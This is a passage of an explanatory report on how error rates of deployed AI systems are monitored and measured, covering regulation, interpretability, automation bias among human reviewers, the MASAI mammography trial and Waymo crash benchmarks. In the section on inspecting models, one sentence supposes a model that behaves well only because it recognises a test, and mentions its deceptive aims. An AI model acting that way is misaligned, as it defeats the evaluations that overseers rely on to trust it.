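*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) gives the broadest account of the obstacles. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published it as NIST AI 800-4. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and a group of 157 people. Staff also reviewed 87 papers and sorted what they read and heard into six categories of monitoring.

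| Category | Main question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

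Error rates fall mainly under functionality, so an organisation could work hard on most of this list without learning how often its system is wrong.

In the functionality category, practitioners lack reliable labelled data from live use and struggle to detect drift and follow results over a long period. Many have no agreed baseline or threshold that requires action. Across all six categories, they complained of high costs, weak incentives to share bad news and a lack of trusted standards. One participant observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and another that pop-up surveys mostly get answers from unhappy users.

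Rao and colleagues collected opinions, so their report shows what specialists find difficult but not how common each problem is. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had only offline or controlled tests, and nine had an evaluation in live use. An organisation that buys a monitoring tool will therefore often not know how many failures the tool misses, just as it does not know how many errors the monitored system makes.

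### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them according to a written plan. Article 73 requires these providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, to the authorities. The deadline for reporting an incident is two to 15 days, depending on its type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, which is still the formal date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and the two articles have nothing to apply to without those rules. In practice, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already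 covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for incident reporting.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Whether providers will have to audit random samples may depend on that guidance. Incident reports alone would serve some of the aims that the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) sets for them, such as detecting risks early, but would not yield an error rate.

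The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports that the agency's draft guidance of January 2025, which is not binding, says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. According to MedTech Dive, the head of the FDA's device centre has said that a final version is planned. It is in the second of two groups on an FDA list of planned guidance.

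The FDA has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports the agency's view that current test methods do not predict well how devices behave in changing conditions. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is for discussion only and does not propose a policy change.

Manufacturers replied that existing rules are enough because they already require companies to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). They may be right that a separate system for AI would duplicate paperwork, but complaints depend on somebody noticing the error. If a program begins to miss twice as many tumours, most of the affected patients and doctors will not know for months, and may never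 connect a late diagnosis with the software.

Monitoring matters more when devices change after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can agree a plan for future changes with the FDA and then make those changes without a new application, provided the device remains safe and effective. Without labelled cases from the new version, it is hard to see how the manufacturer would know that the device is still safe and effective.

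### The public as test subjects

The 1,600 people who received the insurer's extra wrong decisions never agreed to take part in its monitoring. A drug trial would have needed their consent, review by an ethics committee and a rule for stopping early. An organisation that relies on monitoring can therefore seem to be experimenting on the public.

An audit after release does not harm the people affected by the system's errors, since without it they would have suffered the same errors and nobody would have learned from them. Their complaint is about the decision to release the system, and it is strong when the organisation could have found the problem beforehand. For example, a trial on known speakers could have revealed the mistakes in the Home Office's voice check before any student lost a visa.

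It is weaker when no feasible test would have settled the matter, because somebody then has to go first or nobody can ever use the system. What matters in that case is whether the people at risk also stand to benefit, whether they can refuse, and whether the organisation can repair the damage. An insurer that discovers the rise after 16 weeks can review all 160,000 claims it decided in that time and pay the ones it wrongly denied. It can also audit heavily at the start, when it knows least. A hospital can't do the same for patients who have died. (Pilots, which expose fewer people, come in a later section.)

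Even a perfect audit can't prevent the first catastrophic failure, because it detects failures only after they happen. Suppose a system makes a fatal mistake once in 10 million decisions. At 10,000 decisions a week, the first one will come after 19 years on average, and a weekly audit of 50 decisions has a one-in-200 chance of including it. A faulty update could also cause harm in every hospital that uses the system at once, before auditors have labeled any of its decisions.

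Near misses can give warning of a fatal mistake if it also occurs in milder, more frequent forms. Bishop's argument for repairing faults as they appear relies on this. If every failure of some kind is fatal, there are no milder ones to learn from. Anyone who cannot accept even one such failure has to prevent it before the decision takes effect, either by understanding the system well enough to foresee the mistake or by having a person catch it.

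## Whether explanations or human review can replace measurement

Understanding a system and having a person check its decisions both seem like substitutes for knowing its error rate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for insisting that people understand the system.

### The case against black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if people can't see how it works, either because it is too complex or because it is kept secret. An interpretable model has a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules.

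Rudin starts from the need for officials to check a prediction and combine it with facts the model lacks. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. This is hard when they can't see what went into the score. The program also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

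Developers often attach an explanation to a black-box model. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and Rudin argues that people should not rely on it. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary, and one that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases. Even when the two models agree, they may be using different factors. An imitation of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record might use race instead, because race is correlated with both.

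Rudin argues that black boxes are not generally more accurate than models people can read when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. In Broward County, Florida, three rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, changing the algorithm made at most a 1% difference, but readable models helped the team find faults in the data and improve the predictions significantly.

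Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This would have to be a legal rule, since companies profit from secret models and seldom bear the consequences of individual mistakes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states the proposal more strictly, banning a black box unless its deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

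Both versions require someone to measure and compare the models' accuracy. When nobody can, the first allows the black box until someone shows that a readable model is as accurate, while the second forbids it because the deployer can't provide the required proof.

An interpretable model can have an unknown error rate too. Someone reading the three Florida rules can see that they will never flag a 45-year-old with a clean record, but can't tell how many 19-year-old men will be arrested again.

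The claim about accuracy is also weaker for images and free text, which don't come with ready-made facts that a simple model could use. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and Rudin accepts that the meaning varies by field. This would make the rule on interpretable models hard to enforce, because a company could call a decision tree with 200 conditions interpretable and a court would have no agreed test for whether it was.

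### Trusting what works

Medicine is the standard counterexample to the demand that people understand how something works before relying on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. They have also harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. The argument implies that a hospital harms patients for the sake of an explanation if it rejects an accurate opaque model in favour of a less accurate readable one. Critics reply that doctors may get better results from a less accurate model if they understand it well enough to use it properly, which is possible, but it would take a trial to show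 it.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend relying on the results of computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for a person to check. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an analogy from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good cup of espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made the first cup by luck.

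Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge

They add that people must have reasons to think these sources are reliable, and admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

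"Most of the time" is a low standard for high-stakes decisions, because a system that wrongly denies one claim in a hundred would meet it. Of the four sources, only comparison with observations and the history of use can show how often a system is wrong. Different models can share the same errors, and Durán and Formanek call expert knowledge a rather weak source.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against equating reliability with a good test score. Its example is a neural network that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with an AUROC of about 0.95. When the developers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because predictive accuracy alone does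 not show that a face reveals criminality.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares relying on opaque AI with a patient's reliance on a doctor whose reasoning the patient can't follow. The comparison is fair, but the patient has reason to trust the doctor because other people have examined the doctor's training and results. Aspirin likewise had a long record of relieving pain, and patients could feel the relief. A good record can therefore justify trust without an explanation, but this offers little help to an organisation whose system has no such record.

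### Permission for a defined use

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a proposal for regulators. The fallacy is to make knowledge of a system's internals the deciding condition for allowing its use. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw permission.

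Konrad and colleagues would give permission for a particular use, never for a model in general. The use must have defined limits, outputs that others can check independently, monitoring after release, a named accountable party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Failing any one of these conditions would block approval. Many existing products would fail this standard. They cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA, of which only 62 had documents that included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

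Understanding a model may not be enough to correct it. In a clinical study, the model's internal activity revealed hazards 53 percentage points more often than its answers did.

The proposal is sensible, but it does not guarantee that anybody knows the error rate. The scheme records each condition as present or absent, and a statistically valid monitoring plan counts as monitoring before it has produced any results. A system could therefore pass on its first day, when people have only a rough idea of how often it will be wrong. Konrad and colleagues say, however, that passing only allows a regulator to consider approval. Where nobody has a plausible way to check the outputs, they would forbid the system to act alone but let it advise a named, accountable person. How safe this is depends on how well that person catches the system's mistakes.

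### What looking inside can reveal

Knowing how a system works can show where it will fail before anyone has labelled data from that setting. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on some of the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes what appears to be the same model, which had learned to recognise images from a machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk. Its performance fell sharply when researchers tested it on outside data.

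Such a shortcut can do well on a test at one hospital and fail at others. Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, 200 of them on a portable machine. Pneumonia is present in 160 of those 200 and in 40 of the other 800. A model that looks only for the word "portable" on the X-ray is wrong about 80 patients, or 8%. At a second hospital, where 20% of patients also have pneumonia but every machine is portable, the model flags everybody and is wrong 80% of the time. At a third, with the same share of pneumonia but no portable machines, it flags nobody and misses every case. Testing the model on a million more X-rays from the first hospital would only confirm the 8% error rate, but a doctor who knew about the shortcut could predict both failures.

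Rudin is probably right that an interpretable model would have exposed the shortcut, but the researchers also found it in their black-box model, and testing on outside data also suggested a problem. Inspection has the greatest advantage when there are no outside data to test on, such as when a hospital is about to replace its machines.

Knowing how a system works can also rule out a failure. For example, a developer can build a loan model so that, all else being equal, a higher income never raises the predicted risk. Testing could not establish this, even if it never found a failure. Inspection may also help when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a model's deceptive aims, but they do not accept that it should be required for every approval.

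Finding one shortcut by inspecting a model does not rule out others, and removing it does not establish how often the corrected model will be wrong.

### What a reviewer can check

A human reviewer adds more when an answer is easier to check than to produce. If a chatbot cites a court ruling, a clerk can look it up in a minute. If a program writes a proof in a formal language, software can check every step. But if a model reports that a scan shows no tumour, a radiologist can only check by reading the whole scan again, and may miss a tumour that the model missed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work showing that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, grows as answers become harder to verify.

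Suppose a system is wrong on a share e of decisions. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, the catch rate, but also wrongly overturns a share f of its correct decisions. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)

The table assumes a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and overturns 1% of correct decisions.

| Error rate of the system alone | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% |
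| 2% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% |

The same reviewer halves the errors of a poor system and multiplies those of an excellent one by ten. An organisation that knows how often the reviewer catches errors (c) and overturns correct answers (f) still needs a rough idea of the system's error rate (e) to tell whether review helps. The exception is when an easy check catches nearly every error and almost never overturns a correct answer, because the final error rate then stays low even if the system is often wrong.

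### Evidence on people working with AI

Experiments broadly fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

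People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

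The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations lost accuracy when people had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain when people created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19), but that gain could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

The experiments varied widely, and many used online workers with no special training, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a similar pattern in an update covering generative AI, published in *AutoAnalysis* and based on 420 mostly newer papers. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). This time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, and combinations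 did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and reading those papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and acknowledge that this was too few for a formal test. Even if they had found no mistakes, the agents could have been wrong about nearly 10% of papers.

Reviewers can also trust a good system too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI ranked cases better than 78% of them did, but seeing its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave those assessments too little weight. The lead researcher, Pranav Rajpurkar, proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they are unsure. This could avoid the losses from doctors needlessly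 overruling the AI, but nobody would check the confident cases, so someone would have to measure the AI's error rate on them.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. The model read clinicians' notes during consultations and raised a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the gap was well within the range of chance.

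An expert panel examined 1,000 of the red alerts. It rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and judged 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified. In at least 439 cases, a clinician wrongly failed to follow good advice in full. This minimum assumes that the unjustified responses include every response to the other 82 alerts and every response that followed the advice in full.

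AI advice can still improve doctors' decisions. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors followed 50.5% of the relevant guidelines on their own and 70.0% after reading an AI's recommendations, and they made very few harmful changes. Most of their original mistakes were omissions, such as a missing test. A doctor who didn't think of a test may still recognise fairly easily that it is appropriate when the AI suggests it.

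### Planting errors to test reviewers

Human review has its own error rate, the share of the system's mistakes that the reviewer misses. Researchers have measured it by giving reviewers wrong answers on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

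Training doctors to use AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Doctors who received only sound suggestions chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound suggestions, they were right on only about 62% of the others. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so accuracy on the cases with planted errors might have been lower if everyone had.

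Some studies find less harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias at a rate of about 7% among users of a pathology tool. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports another pathology trial, in which doctors adopted the AI's mistake after being right without it in 0.2% of observations. Those observations include ones where the AI was right, so 0.2% is not the share of AI errors that doctors failed to catch.

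Warnings can improve a reviewer's performance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's answers to six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because other models are more likely to notice an error that a researcher inserted than one they would make themselves.

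Another remedy is to hide doubtful answers. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate predictions made clinicians less accurate. Withholding those predictions reduced the damage overall, but clinicians then became more likely to leave patients untreated when they needed treatment.

An organisation can test its own reviewers the same way. It takes cases whose correct answers it knows, attaches wrong answers to some, and mixes them at random into the reviewers' normal work. Reviewers may know that tests happen but not which cases are tests. Somebody has to stop any missed error before it affects a real person. Neither expert in the visa case had such results for the listeners who checked the software's matches.

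If reviewers catch 130 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is 65%, with a 95% range of about 58% to 72%. Adding cases known to have correct answers shows how often reviewers overturn good decisions. The planted errors should be rare so that they don't change how reviewers work. If one case in 100 contains a planted error and each reviewer handles 50 cases a day, ten reviewers will need 40 working days to see 200 planted errors.

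The catch rate can also give a rough estimate of the system's error rate. Suppose the reviewers find 130 genuine errors in 10,000 decisions. If they catch 65% of genuine errors too, the system made about 200 and they missed 70. But if genuine errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 30% of them, the system made about 430 and they missed 300.

Planted errors therefore need to resemble real ones. Mistakes from a random audit are the best source, since they include some that reviewers missed. Mistakes from complaints are probably easier to notice, because someone has already noticed them. Frequency also matters, because a reviewer who has not seen a mistake for weeks may pay less attention. In the experiments with mammograms and written cases, by contrast, 30% to 50% of the suggestions were wrong in the part that tested the reviewers. Planted errors also cannot test whether reviewers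 would catch a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

The share of errors that reviewers catch can also fall over time. Medical Economics reports that doctors may lose skill at tasks they hand over to AI, as researchers have already documented among endoscopists. A reviewer who rarely makes a diagnosis unaided may get worse at recognising a wrong one, so an organisation that relies on review has to keep retesting its reviewers.

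## What "better on average" means and how it is shown

An organisation that only has to choose between two ways of making decisions may not need to know how often either is wrong. It can assign cases to each at random and compare what happens to people, as the hospital in the section on monitoring does when it hides an alarm's alerts for some patients.

In that example, 50 patients in 1,000 die when the hospital hides the alerts and 40 when doctors see them. Some would have died even if every decision had been right. Call that number b, and call the deaths that wrong decisions caused h₁ in the first group and h₂ in the second. In large groups, random assignment makes b nearly the same in both, so it cancels:

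(b + h₁) − (b + h₂) = h₁ − h₂ = 10

Wrong decisions may have caused 15 deaths in the first group and 5 in the second, or 40 and 30. The hospital can't tell which, but either way the alerts saved about ten patients in 1,000, allowing for chance variation. Doctors may still have made more mistakes with the alerts than without them, if those mistakes did less harm.

### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers made such a comparison in breast cancer screening, where errors are hard to count because a woman whose mammogram looks clear has no further tests. A missed cancer stays hidden until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening, so the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial waited for missed cancers to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934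 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022.

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table adds group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper.

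| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The researchers decided in advance to call the AI method "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% range from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly passed. That range is also consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a sixth. If the true rates are those in the table, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, for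 an 80% chance of showing that the AI method reduces interval cancers at all.

The evidence that radiologists found more cancers with AI is much firmer, but what it means is less clear. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless the difference is due to chance, the rest of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis, and it harms patients by leading to unnecessary treatment. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks overdiagnosis is not the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but confirming it would take longer follow-up.

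Overdiagnosis could also inflate the sensitivity figures. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from 74% to about 78%.

None of these figures is an error rate for the program or for the radiologists. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that an interval cancer may have been visible on the mammogram and missed, invisible to mammography, or not yet present. Telling these cases apart takes a separate study, such as *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), in which two experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer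 and classed each as clear, as showing minimal signs, or as a miss.

The trial also does not show who gained and who lost. The difference of 11 would be the same if the AI method had spared 11 women an interval cancer and harmed nobody, or if it had spared 40 and missed 29 whose cancers two radiologists would have caught. Each woman was in only one group, so nobody can find out which women would have done better in the other.

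Detection was also higher with AI in studies without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings when Denmark's national programme introduced AI, and that it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women. On their own, these results would be weaker evidence, because the women screened with AI may have differed from the others. Alongside MASAI, they mainly suggest that the gain in detection isn't limited to that trial.

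### Building a benchmark for human drivers

Nobody assigns car journeys at random to robotaxis and human drivers, so researchers have to construct the comparison group from records. Waymo publishes the largest comparison of this kind. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company calculates that average human drivers would have had 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death over the same distance, while its cars had about three, a reduction of 95%. For crashes involving any injury, it calculates a reduction of 82%, from just over 1,000 to about 180. Because there were so few serious crashes, chance alone means the true reduction in them could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

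The result depends on the 58 as much as on the three. To estimate the 58, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which leaves out freeways. It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's own record counts vehicles. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's record with the 1.9 would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

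Human drivers crash more per mile in dense parts of a city, where robotaxis do much of their driving. Waymo next adjusts for this with the reweighting described earlier for test sets, weighting the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there.

Finally, many people don't report their crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Waymo must report even minor crashes, so it divides the human rate for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises that rate by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities, but the main finding would hold even if it were far off. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for serious injuries because it has no comparable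 estimate for them, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

Some differences remain uncorrected. Crash rates are higher late at night, for instance, but the mileage data are annual averages, so the benchmark can't account for the hours when robotaxis operate. The company also chose the method itself, although it publishes the data and researchers can repeat the calculation.

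### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, approached unreported crashes from the other side. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, added nothing to the human figures. They read the companies' reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed the crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. Of 736 genuine crashes on public roads, 22% remained, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no human driver. (The study is independent of Waymo, though it had to use the company's mileage figures.)

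| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The places where people drive most count most in the human total. Weighting that total by where Waymo drove instead gives a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities has little effect on the result.

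The Austin figure was based on only two crashes, so the true rate could have been anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

San Francisco is more instructive because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses count different kinds of crash, but they also use different estimates of how often human drivers crash. In Phoenix, Waymo's human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, or 1.33 before correcting for unreported crashes, which is the same as Teoh and colleagues' figure. In San Francisco, Waymo's uncorrected benchmark is 4.6, while theirs is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the crowded streets where its cars spend their time. Waymo's choice is the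 better match in principle, but it makes a large part of the advantage in San Francisco depend on a model of how risk varies from street to street. Robotaxis crash less in both analyses, but the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

Breaking the crashes down by type leaves very few of each. Waymo's cars collided with cyclists three times, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with a 95% range from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be much better or much worse than the human one. Waymo's later and larger count has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

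In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, the institute's president, said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that federal data aren't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. The researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival that has since stopped driverless service, but could not calculate a crash rate without mileage data. Waymo's good record is therefore no evidence about other companies' safety. Waymo supports the call for fuller reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*.

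Teoh and colleagues also say that reading every report by hand can't continue as fleets grow. A language model could read them instead, but the companies write the reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 extract details from the reports and checked its answers against their coded fields. The model identified seven of the 26 crashes where the self-driving car struck the other party, apparently because it followed the company's account.

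### Crashes, errors and deaths

Crash rates measure harm but are a poor guide to how often the software makes a mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. All 48 count against Waymo in its own comparison, which includes crashes regardless of fault.

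Some mistakes are never counted. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so this one would be left out even if it had happened on an ordinary street. The rule is fair, since police records also leave out human drivers who cause a crash without being in it, but it could favour a machine that tends to stop in awkward places.

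People care most about deaths, but the evidence on them is still limited. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have included 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and there were none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

By June 2026, human drivers would have been expected to have about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars had driven. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. Its three or so crashes with a serious injury or worse include any fatal ones, except where it couldn't get the police report. Zero fatal crashes would be strong evidence that the cars save lives. Three would be weak evidence, since cars no safer than human drivers would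 do at least that well 15% of the time by chance. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock said must pass without a death, but it combines many versions of the software.

Even deaths require interpretation. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. There are so few deaths in total that counting or excluding one such case could change the comparison.

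### What an average can hide

A system can halve the overall error rate and still make things worse for some people. Suppose staff are wrong in 2% of cases for every group. A program is wrong in 1% of cases overall, but its error rate is 5% for a group that accounts for a tenth of cases and 0.56% for everyone else. A trial would correctly show that the program is better on average, but members of the smaller group would be two and a half times as likely to suffer an error as before.

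Trials often can't detect whether a system that is better on average is worse for a particular group. The margin of error for a group with a tenth of the cases is about three times as wide as for the whole sample. In MASAI, a group containing a tenth of the women would have had eight or nine interval cancers in each arm. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI at different ages and breast densities, which is encouraging, but the gain was only in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they began.

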